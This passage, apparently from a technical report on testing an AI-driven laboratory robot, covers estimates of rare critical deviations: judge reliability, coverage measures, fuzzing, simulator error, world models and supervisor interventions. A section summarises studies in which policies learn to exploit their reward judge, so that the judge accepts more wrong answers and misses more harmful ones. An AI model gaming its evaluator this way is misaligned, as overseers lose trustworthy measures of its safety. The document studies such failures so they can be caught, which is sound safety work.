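Chen and colleagues tested whether the model Qwen3-VL-32B could recognise an unsafe task from the instruction and a camera image. It detected every electrical and fire hazard, 73% of the chemical hazards and none of the hazards to property. It also flagged 13% of the safe tasks in the chemical group as unsafe. An overall detection rate of 77% would therefore be a poor guide for a laboratory where chemical hazards matter most or irreplaceable samples are the main concern.

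A small validation can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In SayDo, a language model judged the answers in the four settings without step-by-step control. Alt labelled 50 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 48 of the verdicts (96%). But the judge had scored only three of the 50 as unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of them. On tasks containing a hazard, Alt agreed with all 33 of the judge's safe verdicts, but up to 8.7% of such verdicts could still be wrong. The 47% unsafe rate in the simulator does not depend on this judge, because programs scored those episodes from the recorded positions and contents of the objects. If the judge flags too many answers as unsafe, the true unsafe rate in chat is below 14% and the gap between chat and the simulator is larger than reported.

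### Testing with the judge that supplied the reward

A model that supplied the reward in training can be an unreliable judge of the test runs, because the policy has been trained to get high scores from it, including where those scores are wrong. *ShieldVLA* (2026), for example, uses safety scores from a vision-language model as training targets for a robot policy. Reusing that model to label the policy's test runs would be convenient, but it would have this problem.

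Suppose the laboratory's robot commits 100 critical deviations per million transfers before training, and the judge catches 90 of them. Training penalises only those 90 and reduces them to one. The ten that the judge misses earn full reward and remain, so the true rate is now 11 per million, but the judge catches only one. Correcting for the 90% catch rate measured before training gives 1.1 per million, which is too low because the judge now catches only one deviation in 11. This example assumes that the missed deviations do not increase, but they will if they help the robot earn more reward.

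Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect with small language models trained on school mathematics. The reward came from a fixed judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. On problems kept out of training, its acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% even though the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but the share it accepted from the same model still rose from 16% to 47%.

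Robot experiments have produced similar failures. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose during training although the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the only reward, robots failed mainly by learning behaviour that the models wrongly scored as progress. Neither result concerns critical deviations, but a judge that scores failure as progress could also reward a dangerous shortcut.

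Lee and colleagues studied harmful output directly by training two chat models with Jev's verdicts as the reward and using other judges to measure the harm that remained. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a response was harmless, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs by their main measure. In one run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training was faster at removing the harm that Jev could detect, as in the laboratory example.

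The result was worse when the reward was 1 for a probability of harm below one half and 0 otherwise. Confidently passed harm then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both with a Llama model. Successful attacks on a standard test of harmful behaviour still fell from 29% to about 16%, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the increase. The size of the increase is uncertain because in the human audit, which covered runs with the probability reward, people agreed with only about 13% of the confident misses that the main reference judge had marked as unsafe or controversial.

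Developers can try to predict before training which loophole a model is most likely to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right kind in only six of these runs, and the judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. The researchers had planted these answers in the starting models because they were otherwise too rare to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, also concludes that a systematic error in a judge matters if the policy can reach the situation that triggers it. For a robot, testers could stage the failures that the untrained policy already produces and see which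 ones the reward model accepts.

Using a different model as the judge in the final test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed in the human-labelled set, the open safety model Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about three. A physical measurement is less likely to share the errors of a model that judges from video. In the laboratory, a scale under the receiving flask can reveal a wrong volume, and indicator paper on the bench can show an acid spill that the camera missed.

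## How much of the situation space the tests cover

Even a judge that never erred could only label the runs that testers gave it. Suppose the invented laboratory's robot passes every test, and the tests resemble 99% of its future transfers. The other 1% could still contain any number of critical deviations. The overall rate depends both on how often the agent fails in situations like those tested and on how much of its future work is unlike them. If r is the critical-deviation rate in the tested kinds of situation, u the share of future work that consists of other kinds, and v the rate in those, then

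p = (1 − u) r + u v.

More runs of the same kinds lower the upper bound on r but do not change u. If r is zero and u is 1%, p could be anywhere from zero to 1%, and 1% is 10,000 times the laboratory's target of one in a million. Testers use coverage measures to argue that u is small, but most of these measures give the share of a list or grid that the tests covered, which is little evidence of the share of future work they covered.

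### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated limits within which the operator may use the agent. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. For the laboratory, it could be open vessels of up to one litre, 40 listed liquids, normal lighting and nobody within reach of the arm. Two laboratories with the same domain can have very different rates of critical deviations, because they can differ in their operating distribution, which is how often each allowed situation occurs.

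A limit on the domain reduces u only if something enforces it. A barcode reader can block a pressurised vessel, but no device can enforce a rule against confusing labels. If technicians put an unlisted liquid on the bench once in 10,000 transfers, those transfers are part of the robot's work even if the document excludes them, and testers need to know whether the robot refuses them. A narrower domain is easier to cover but makes the robot less useful.

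### Classes of scenario

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the domain into classes and count how many the tests have reached. The laboratory could combine five groups of liquid, four types of container and three states of the bench into 60 classes, and add more classes from its hazard analysis.

If the tests reach 59 of the 60 classes, coverage is 98%, whether the missing class makes up a fifth of the work or one transfer in a million. Even at full coverage, a single run without failure in a class only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate there is below 95%. Lowering that bound to 1% in every class takes about 300 runs without failure per class, or 18,000 in total. Even then, a class such as "acid, glass flask, crowded bench" contains many arrangements, and the tests may miss a failure that occurs in only one of them.

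### Combinations of factors

Accidents often need two or more conditions at once, such as a worn label and dim light. Combinatorial testing describes each situation by a set of factors and counts the combinations in the tests. If the laboratory chooses ten factors with four values each, including the liquid, the container, the lighting, the state of the label and the wording of the instruction, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The fleet would need about two years to run each of them once.

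Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each choice of two factors, so covering all 720 takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

With ten factors, even 16 tests are not enough. Each pair of values would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could have the same values for two factors. But each value of a factor would appear in four tests, so every test would share its value for that factor with three others. Those three would have to be different tests for each factor, so ten factors would require 30 other tests, and there are only 15. Programs that construct such sets usually need around 30 tests for a problem of this size. Choosing 30 tests at random would leave about 100 of the 720 pairs untested.

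If two particular values always cause a failure when they occur together, a test set that contains every pair is certain to reveal it. The set is more likely to miss a failure that needs three particular values than to find it, because any three factors have 64 combinations of values and 30 tests can contain at most 30 of them. The chance of finding a failure that needs four values is at most 12%.

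The guarantee also fails if the agent's behaviour is random. In 30 tests, each pair appears about twice. If the agent fails in 1% of the runs that contain a certain pair, the tests have about a 2% chance of revealing that failure. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 appearances of the pair, and testing all 720 pairs that often takes at least 4,800 runs. This is still practical, and if no run failed, it would put an upper bound of about 1% on the average failure rate for each pair. But 1% is far higher than one in a million, and the method gives equal weight to pairs that arise every hour and pairs that arise once a decade.

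### States and neurons

An episode passes through many states after its starting situation, and testers can measure how many of these the agent has visited. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) divided each dimension of the state into 100 intervals and counted the cells that their tests reached. With five dimensions, there are ten billion cells. On a task in which three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, their method, AIProbe, reached less than one cell in 100 million, though it covered far more than two rival methods.

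Testers therefore cannot get a high score on such a grid for a robot with cameras unless they make the cells very coarse. Reaching every cell would show that the agent had acted at least once in each region of the space. The agent might still fail elsewhere in the same cell, or reach the same state by a different route and act differently because of what it remembers.

State-action coverage records which actions the agent has taken in each state. If a policy always chooses the same action in a given state, this adds nothing to state coverage, because the other actions never occur. It is more informative for a policy that samples its actions. The planner writes "100" instead of "10" only once in a million requests, so almost any test would leave that state-action pair unvisited. Testers could calculate the rate of critical deviations by trying every action in every state, learning what follows,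 and combining the results with the policy's probabilities, but this is feasible only for very small problems.

Other measures are based on activity inside the neural network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such measures, the earliest from 2017. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of artificial neurons whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. It is borrowed from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that never ran may hide a fault. The analogy is weak, because a fault in a network is seldom confined to one neuron. Two tests that each activate a different half of the neurons give full coverage, although a network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive ones. Full coverage also does not show that any of the outputs were right.

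### Wording as a factor

Language is hard to reduce to four values. An order such as "pour 10 millilitres of the acid into the left flask" has a verb, an amount, a liquid and a destination. With five ways to express each part, there are 625 wordings, and covering every pair of expressions from different parts takes at least 25 of them. Staff will also use wordings that nobody listed.

Testing only some wordings of an instruction can leave a very high failure rate undetected. Watts and Cui's robot model never failed in 50 runs with the word "stove", and those runs alone give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. But the model failed in 98% of runs with "hot plate", so if one user in ten says "hot plate", the overall failure rate is at least 9.8%.

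Testers should therefore spread their runs over many wordings, preferably drawn from real requests in proportion to how often each is used. Paraphrases also let testers detect some errors without a judge that has the right answer. Two orders with the same meaning should lead to the same result, so if "pour the acid" and "add the acid" send the arm to different bottles, at least one of the runs is wrong. The comparison misses the error if both orders send the arm to the same wrong bottle.

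Ambiguous orders need a different criterion. If two bottles of acid are on the bench and the operator asks for "the acid", the robot should ask which one. Testers also have to include clear orders, since a robot that always asks would pass every ambiguous test but be useless. They need to decide in advance which orders count as ambiguous, because almost any order can look ambiguous after a spill.

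Instructions conflict when one forbids what another requires, as in the fridge task of Alt's SayDo benchmark. Testers should vary who gives each instruction, which comes last and how often the operator repeats it, because one of Alt's models acted unsafely far more often when the operator insisted.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search the domain for failures automatically instead of trying to cover it evenly. Fuzzing, a standard method in software security, runs a program on many altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. For a reinforcement learning agent, the input is usually a starting situation, and the equivalent of a crash is whatever the testers define as failure.

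In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) describes STARLA, a method that searches for whole episodes that end in an unsafe state. It groups similar states, uses machine learning to predict which episodes will turn out unsafe, and evolves new episodes toward unsafe outcomes within a limited simulation budget. It ignores runs in which the agent stays safe but earns too little reward. This matters because reward and safety can conflict, as when a car ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner. Zolfagharian pairs the search with a monitor that tracks the agent in use, on the grounds that no test method finds every violation.

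MDPFuzz, published in 2022, begins with random starting situations and changes each one slightly. If a small change greatly alters the total reward, the program selects that situation more often for further changes. It keeps a changed situation if the agent earned less reward in it than before, or if the agent's path through the states was unlikely under a statistical model of earlier paths.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared a revised MDPFuzz with four other methods and with random testing. They ran each method five times on each of three simulated tasks, for 12 hours per run. The table shows the results for one driving agent in the simulator CARLA. The last column gives the average number of groups that a clustering program sorted the agent's failing paths into.

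| Method | How it chooses tests | Share of tests that failed | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Without guidance | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Alters sensitive situations | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures that differ in behaviour | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual situations with a diffusion model | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | Prefers situations that are new to a second network | 6.3% | 7.4 |
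| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 3.8% | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, but in CARLA they were nearly all alike. The starting situations that led to failure hardly overlapped between methods, so a laboratory that ran only one method would probably miss failures that another would have found. Random testing did better than several of the specialised methods, particularly on the two simpler tasks, where it ran many more tests in the same time.

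### Why the share of failures is not a rate

All six rows of the table describe the same agent, but the share of failing tests varies fourfold because it depends on how the search chose its tests. Importance sampling could correct for this if testers knew how likely the search was to choose each test and how likely that test is to arise in use. A fuzzer changes its choices after every result, and none of these methods records such probabilities, so testers cannot calculate the weights. As with adaptive stress testing, a search on its own finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur.

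The bias can go in either direction. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests, then counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure. Their method starts with the situations a person expects to be hardest, then spreads into untested regions. On a task where a cart balances a pole, it needed 63 tests on average, while random testing needed 492 and MDPFuzz needed 2,341. Treating one failure in 63 tests as the agent's failure rate would give seven times the rate in random tests, and treating one in 2,341 that way would give one fifth of it. MDPFuzz did badly because every successful episode earned the same reward, so rewards couldn't guide its search towards failures. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, situations close to the failures earned low rewards,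 and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing.

Even the random tests do not measure how often an agent would fail in use. Lin and colleagues drew starting positions and speeds evenly from fixed ranges, which is convenient but does not match the distribution of conditions in any real use. Kang and colleagues counted a driving test as a failure if the car hit something or did not reach its destination within 200 steps, but a late arrival is seldom a critical deviation.

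Some of the tests an agent fails are impossible to pass. Mehta and colleagues had a separate planner attempt every task, and counted a failure against the agent only if the planner succeeded. On a grid with lava tiles, their undamaged agent failed about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks, and the planner could not solve any of those either. Kang and colleagues excluded impossible tests by counting a failure only when a second, stronger agent passed. This method also excludes solvable situations in which both agents fail, and those may be the most dangerous.

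A published "failure probability" needs the same scrutiny as a violation rate. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained an agent to choose, from 20 changes to a simulated scene such as a red table or a green cube, the one most likely to make a robot fail. They then used the agent's probability of choosing each change as the robot's probability of failing under it. Because these numbers add up to one across the 20 changes, a robot that always failed under all of them could score 5% for each, while a robot that failed only occasionally, and only with a red table, could score nearly 100% for the red table. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low value does not imply a low risk, but they still wrongly interpret the numbers as the probability of failure in a given environment. The numbers can rank the weaknesses of one robot if the search worked well.

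### Different failures and reusable tests

Finding different kinds of failure helps a developer repair an agent more than finding many versions of the same one. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) built a search that favours tests with a high predicted chance of failure that also differ from the tests already chosen. On a parking task, it found a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, compared with 14.5 failures of 5 kinds for a search based only on predicted failure. On a driving task, it found 5.5 kinds instead of 3. With a simulated humanoid, both searches found only one kind.

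Whether two failures count as different kinds depends on how testers measure the difference. Bartlett and colleagues grouped the parking and driving failures by the vehicle's path. In the laboratory, that method would group a dropped bottle of water with a dropped bottle of acid if the arm moved the same way, so testers there would also need to group failures by their consequences.

Developers would also like to reuse their tests on the next version of the agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how well this works on four simple video games. They used MDPFuzz to find situations in which one policy failed, then ran 20 other policies of similar strength from the same situations. The others failed in 24% of the cases in Breakout and in 88% in Space Invaders. Every policy will fail an impossible test, and in Space Invaders only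 38% of the tests were passed by any of 15 strong policies. But impossible tests don't fully explain the difference between the games. When Betten and colleagues kept only situations that some policy had passed, and preferred those that many policies had failed, the failure rate in Space Invaders was over 90%.

In Breakout, about three quarters of the runs by other policies went well in situations where the first policy had failed. An old test suite can therefore show whether old faults have returned after retraining. But the new version may have faults in other situations, so passing the old tests is weak evidence that it is reliable, and each version needs its own search for faults.

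### Do higher coverage scores go with more faults?

Guo and colleagues list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. A correlation between coverage and the number of faults found would not settle it, because both tend to rise with the number of tests.

The best evidence on whether coverage guidance helps find faults comes from *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rewrote MDPFuzz and a version of it without coverage guidance (the familiarity model), and gave both 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The version without guidance found at least as many faults on every task, including 33% more in CARLA and nearly three times as many in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original study reached the opposite conclusion, but its code contained serious bugs. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks,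 so the search itself was useful. They only matched random testing on the task where the agent failed least often, in about 0.5% of cases, and critical deviations should be far rarer than that.

The results for SeqDivFuzz support the same conclusion. It found few failures, which Kang and colleagues attribute partly to its search for unvisited states. It was also slow, but that doesn't fully explain the low number, because on two of the three tasks a smaller share of its tests failed than in random testing.

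In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, higher state coverage only sometimes came with more distinct failures. AIProbe had the most of both on three of the five tasks. On a walking task, where coverage was measured by types of ground, it had the lowest coverage of the three methods but found about 7,900 distinct failures, compared with 658 for the method with the highest coverage. On the lava grid, its coverage was nearly a hundred times that of CureFuzz, but it found about a thirtieth as many distinct failures. The methods also ran different numbers of tests, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of coverage.

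One reason to still measure coverage is that low coverage can reveal that a large test suite is repetitive. When Betten and colleagues chose the 2,500 hardest situations in Space Invaders without regard to variety, the policies met about 2 distinct observations per test. When they required variety, the number rose to about 31. None of this evidence supports treating high coverage as a sign that few faults remain.

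### Situations that have not appeared yet

Testers can estimate u directly if they have a random sample of real work. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort n observed situations into classes and count the classes that appeared exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the estimated probability that the next situation belongs to a class not yet seen is

û = N₁/n.

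The reason is short. A class with probability q appears exactly once in n observations with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by n gives, on average,

Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the probability of a class multiplied by the chance that n − 1 observations have missed it. The sum is therefore exactly the average total probability of the classes not yet seen after n − 1 observations, and one more observation hardly changes it. The formula assumes nothing about how many classes exist or how common they are.

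Suppose the laboratory sorts 2,000 transfers, and six classes appear exactly once. Then û is 6/2,000, so about 0.3% of future transfers will fall in classes missing from the record. Because six is a small count, chance alone makes anything from roughly 0.1% to 0.65% plausible.

The 0.3% of transfers that fall in unseen classes amount to 3,000 per million, and the target allows one critical deviation per million. Such coverage would be excellent for most purposes, but to meet this target the agent could fail in at most one of every 3,000 transfers from unseen classes, even if it never failed in a familiar one. The testers can't check this by sampling from the unseen classes, because they don't know what those are.

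To get an upper bound on u, the laboratory can fix its list of classes and then count later transfers that fit none of them. If there are none in m transfers, the bound is about 3/m, as it is whenever no events are observed. Bounding u at one in a million takes about 3 million transfers. These only have to be recorded, so older robots or technicians can carry them out, and several laboratories can pool their records if their work is similar enough.

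The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from the work to come. This assumption fails if the robot handles a delivery of 50 unusual vials one after another. Their class then appears 50 times instead of once, so N₁ stays low and the estimate of the unseen share is too small. The estimate would also be invalid if the laboratory's work changed next year, or if the tests came from a fuzzer, since they would reflect how the fuzzer generates inputs instead of the laboratory's work.

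The estimate û also depends on how finely testers divide situations into classes. With a single class for all transfers, no transfer counts as unseen, but if each exact wording is its own class, nearly every instruction may be new and û approaches 100%. Coarse classes make u small, but the agent can then behave very differently within a class, so clean runs are weaker evidence about the next run in that class. Testers should therefore define the classes before they see the results, and split them wherever they have reason to think the agent's risk changes. A class that appears in the records but not in the agent's tests still counts as uncovered.

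### What an adequate coverage claim contains

A claim about coverage supports a release decision only if it leads to a bound on p. Suppose the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations and stops safely in a share d of them. Then v is at most 1 − d, and

p ≤ r + u(1 − d).

With u at 0.3% and d at 99%, the second term is 30 per million, a hundredth of what it would be without such a stop but still 30 times the target. If the laboratory allots half of its target to unfamiliar situations and can show only that d is at least 99%, u must be no more than one in 20,000. The operator would have to narrow the domain, or add and test the missing classes, until 60,000 further transfers, about six weeks of the fleet's work, produced nothing new.

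| The claim has to state | Example for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| The operating domain and what enforces it | 40 listed liquids, with a barcode reader that refuses all others |
| The classes, fixed before the count | 60 classes of liquid, container and bench, plus any found since |
| Where their frequencies come from | Last year's 500,000 recorded transfers |
| The runs, critical deviations and judge's error rates behind the bound on r | Counts for each class, weighted by use |
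| An upper bound on the unseen share u | One in 20,000, from 60,000 later transfers with nothing new |
| What the agent does in unfamiliar situations | Stops safely in at least 99%, from 300 staged ones without an error |
| What ends the claim | A new version of the policy, a new liquid or a change in the work |

Each number in the table has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident that the bounds on r, u and d all hold at once, the laboratory needs about 37% more data for each.

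The 99% is the hardest number to defend because testers have to invent the 300 unfamiliar situations, and they can't include ones they haven't thought of. They can make the figure more credible by having another team design the situations, or by leaving some known classes of situations out of the agent's training and checking whether the agent stops when it meets them.

The other half of the target, one in two million, is left for r. Showing by direct sampling that r is below this level takes 6 million clean transfers in the covered classes, and the estimate of unseen situations does not reduce that number.

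## Supervised trials on real equipment and gradual release

The invented laboratory's fleet would take twelve years to complete six million clean transfers. The testers can run most of them in a simulator instead, but they then need to measure the simulator's error, which they can do only on real equipment. Real trials have two problems: supervisors step in before some failures happen, and the trials can cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

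### Measuring the simulator's error

If the agent's critical-deviation rate is p on the real bench and p_sim in the simulator, then

p = p_sim + Δ,

where Δ is the simulator's error. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines the gap between simulation and reality as the size of this difference, but for safety the sign matters too. If simulated glass is less slippery than real glass, the simulator hides dropped vials and Δ is positive.

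More simulation does not reduce Δ. If 10 million simulated transfers contain ten critical deviations, the upper bound on p_sim is 1.7 per million. With 100 deviations in 100 million transfers, the bound would fall to about 1.2 per million, but the simulator would still model the glass incorrectly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, therefore recommends reporting the variation within a simulation separately from the uncertainty about how well the simulation matches reality.

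Testers can measure Δ with paired runs. They set up a transfer on the bench, copy the layout, liquid and instruction into the simulator, and run the agent in both. With n such pairs and N further simulated runs, the combined estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f_sim(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [f_real(xᵢ) − f_sim(xᵢ)],

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the average real-minus-simulated difference. Any error the simulator adds to the first term comes off again, on average, in the second, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. The pairs only have to be a random sample of the same situations as the simulated runs.

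Suppose the laboratory's robot spills water in 4% of 10,000 simulated transfers, and 200 paired runs give the following results.

| | Spill in simulation | No spill in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Spill on the bench | 8 | 6 |
| No spill on the bench | 2 | 184 |

The robot spilled 14 times on the bench and 10 times in the matching simulations, so the correction is 4/200, or 2 percentage points. The combined estimate is 6%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The bench runs alone would give 7% with a standard error of 1.8 points, and it would take about 320 bench runs to bring that down to 1.4 points without the simulator. Even unlimited simulation would hardly reduce the combined estimate's standard error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs of bench and simulated runs.

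When failures are uncommon, the variance of the correction grows with the number of pairs that disagree (6 + 2), while the variance of the bench result grows with the number of real spills (8 + 6). The 6 spills that happened only in the real runs count towards both totals, so the simulator helps only if most of the spills it predicts also happen in the matching real run, as 8 of 10 do here.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by how far the robot got through the task. For a policy trained on a single task, 60 paired evaluations and 700 further simulated ones narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For a version of π0, the saving was over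 20%. They also drew repeatedly from their collection of simulated objects to reach 50,000 evaluations, but the more efficient versions of the method stopped improving within 5,000.

In a third experiment, the method saved no real trials. With the hardest starting position left out, π0 did well with most objects, and the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to about −0.05. This suggests the method may be of little help in testing for critical deviations, because a reliable agent's results vary very little, which leaves little for a simulator to predict.

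### Why a few real trials cannot correct a very low rate

Suppose the simulated rate of critical deviations is one per million, the laboratory's target, and 1,000 paired runs produce none on the bench or in the simulator. Every difference is zero, so the correction and its calculated standard error are also zero, and the combined estimate is one per million. The zero standard error makes this result look almost certain, but 1,000 bench runs without a critical deviation are compatible with a real rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 times the target. If the real rate were 50 per million, the testers would still see no critical deviations on the bench 95% of the time.

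A valid interval has to allow for this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) calculates separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, adds them, and assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the correction. For the laboratory, the correction alone would need about 3 million clean pairs to support the target, which is as many real transfers as testing without a simulator would require.

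Other ways of using a simulator have the same limit. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much weight each real trial gets. The weighted estimate is more accurate than a plain average if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. But if none of the real trials contains a failure, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights are.

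Directly comparing the two success rates can also mislead. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) runs 20 simulated and 20 real trials per condition and calls a condition consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference in average scores includes zero. If success rates were near 50%, this test could easily miss a difference of 30 percentage points. If neither set contained a failure, the test would always show agreement, because it builds the interval by resampling the observed results.

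Paired runs are more useful for staged hazards, where a few thousand clean bench runs can be enough. The simulator then helps testers choose which hazards and layouts to stage.

### World models as test environments

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, the world model generates the next ones, and this continues until the task ends. Developers can add a new object by editing the first image, whereas a conventional simulator needs a three-dimensional model and physical properties for every object.

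*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checks it against more than 1,600 real trials, the largest comparison with hardware covered here. For familiar scenes, the team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The adapted model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

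Other world models rank policies much as hardware tests do. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard over eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six, but its world model received the actions that each policy had taken on the real robot, so the policies never reacted to a predicted image. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), changing how the world model was trained raised the average correlation over four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885, and a task with a test tube was among those that improved most.

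Predicted failure rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies fail 40%, 20% and 10% of the time and a world model predicts 20%, 10% and 5%, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is half the real rate. These studies also compare policies that fail often, so they provide no evidence about rates near one in a million.

The direction of the error varies between models. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were on hardware, although there were only five real runs for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a likely reason: its baseline models tended to show a failed grasp as a completed one. Making tasks too easy is the more dangerous error for a laboratory, because the model would show a vial arriving safely when the real one slips. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success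 rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator and not a real robot.

Settings chosen for speed can also change the conclusion. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order, when generating video in only two steps.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a world model a good evaluator, using 2,989 paired trajectories and entries from a public competition. People scored complete episodes on whether the outcome matched the real one and how faithful the video was. Following the robot's actions accurately over a long episode mattered more than short-term visual realism. The 324,000 simulated rollouts reported are short segments, equivalent to about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes at 20 to 30 segments each.

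World models seem most useful for finding dangerous behaviour. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images and let a policy act. Told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. This is good evidence that the failures are real, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in use, because the team chose the edited images to contain hazards.

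The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. If a world model produced a false accident in one episode in 1,000, false accidents would outnumber real ones a thousand to one at the laboratory's target accident rate, and someone would have to check each one on hardware.

### What an intervention hides

In early trials on real equipment, a supervisor watches the agent and takes over when something looks wrong. This prevents harm, but it also prevents the critical deviations that the testers want to count. Suppose a technician supervises 30,000 transfers, intervenes 60 times and sees no critical deviation. The estimated rate is zero if none of the interventions are counted as critical deviations, and 2,000 per million transfers if all of them are.

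If c critical deviations occurred despite the supervisor, and qⱼ is the probability that intervention j prevented one, the estimate is

p̂ = (c + Σ qⱼ) / n.

If the testers conclude that three of the 60 interventions prevented a critical deviation, the estimate is 100 per million, with an upper bound of about 260. Both figures depend on the testers' judgement of what would have happened without each of the 60 interventions.

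The supervisor often can't tell whether the agent would have corrected itself. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study, Tesla drivers described taking over without knowing whether the car would have done so. A nervous supervisor intervenes more often even if the agent is no worse. If the supervisor is slow, an accident can happen before any intervention, since a dropped vial reaches the floor in less than half a second.

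Vehicle developers replay interventions in simulation to estimate whether a collision would have followed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for its driving in and around Phoenix. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover and lets the driving software continue. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, the simulation runs again with a model of human braking and swerving in place of the recorded movement, because the other person might have reacted differently to a car that kept going. If the two still collide, analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

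Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, including minor touches. The simulations estimated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts gives one per 340,000 miles, and counting both gives one per 130,000. Including the simulated contacts also raises the number severe enough to involve an airbag from three to eight. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. If that share refers to the same miles, there were at least 29,000 takeovers, and counting each one as a failure would give at least one failure per 210 miles.

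The replay is more believable than a simulation of a whole trip because it covers only a few seconds after the takeover. Its result still depends on Waymo's own model of how people react, which produces a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. There are so many takeovers that if the replay wrongly showed no contact for one in 1,000 of them, correcting the error would roughly double the number of simulated contacts. The laboratory would have a harder task because it would need to simulate liquids and breaking glass.

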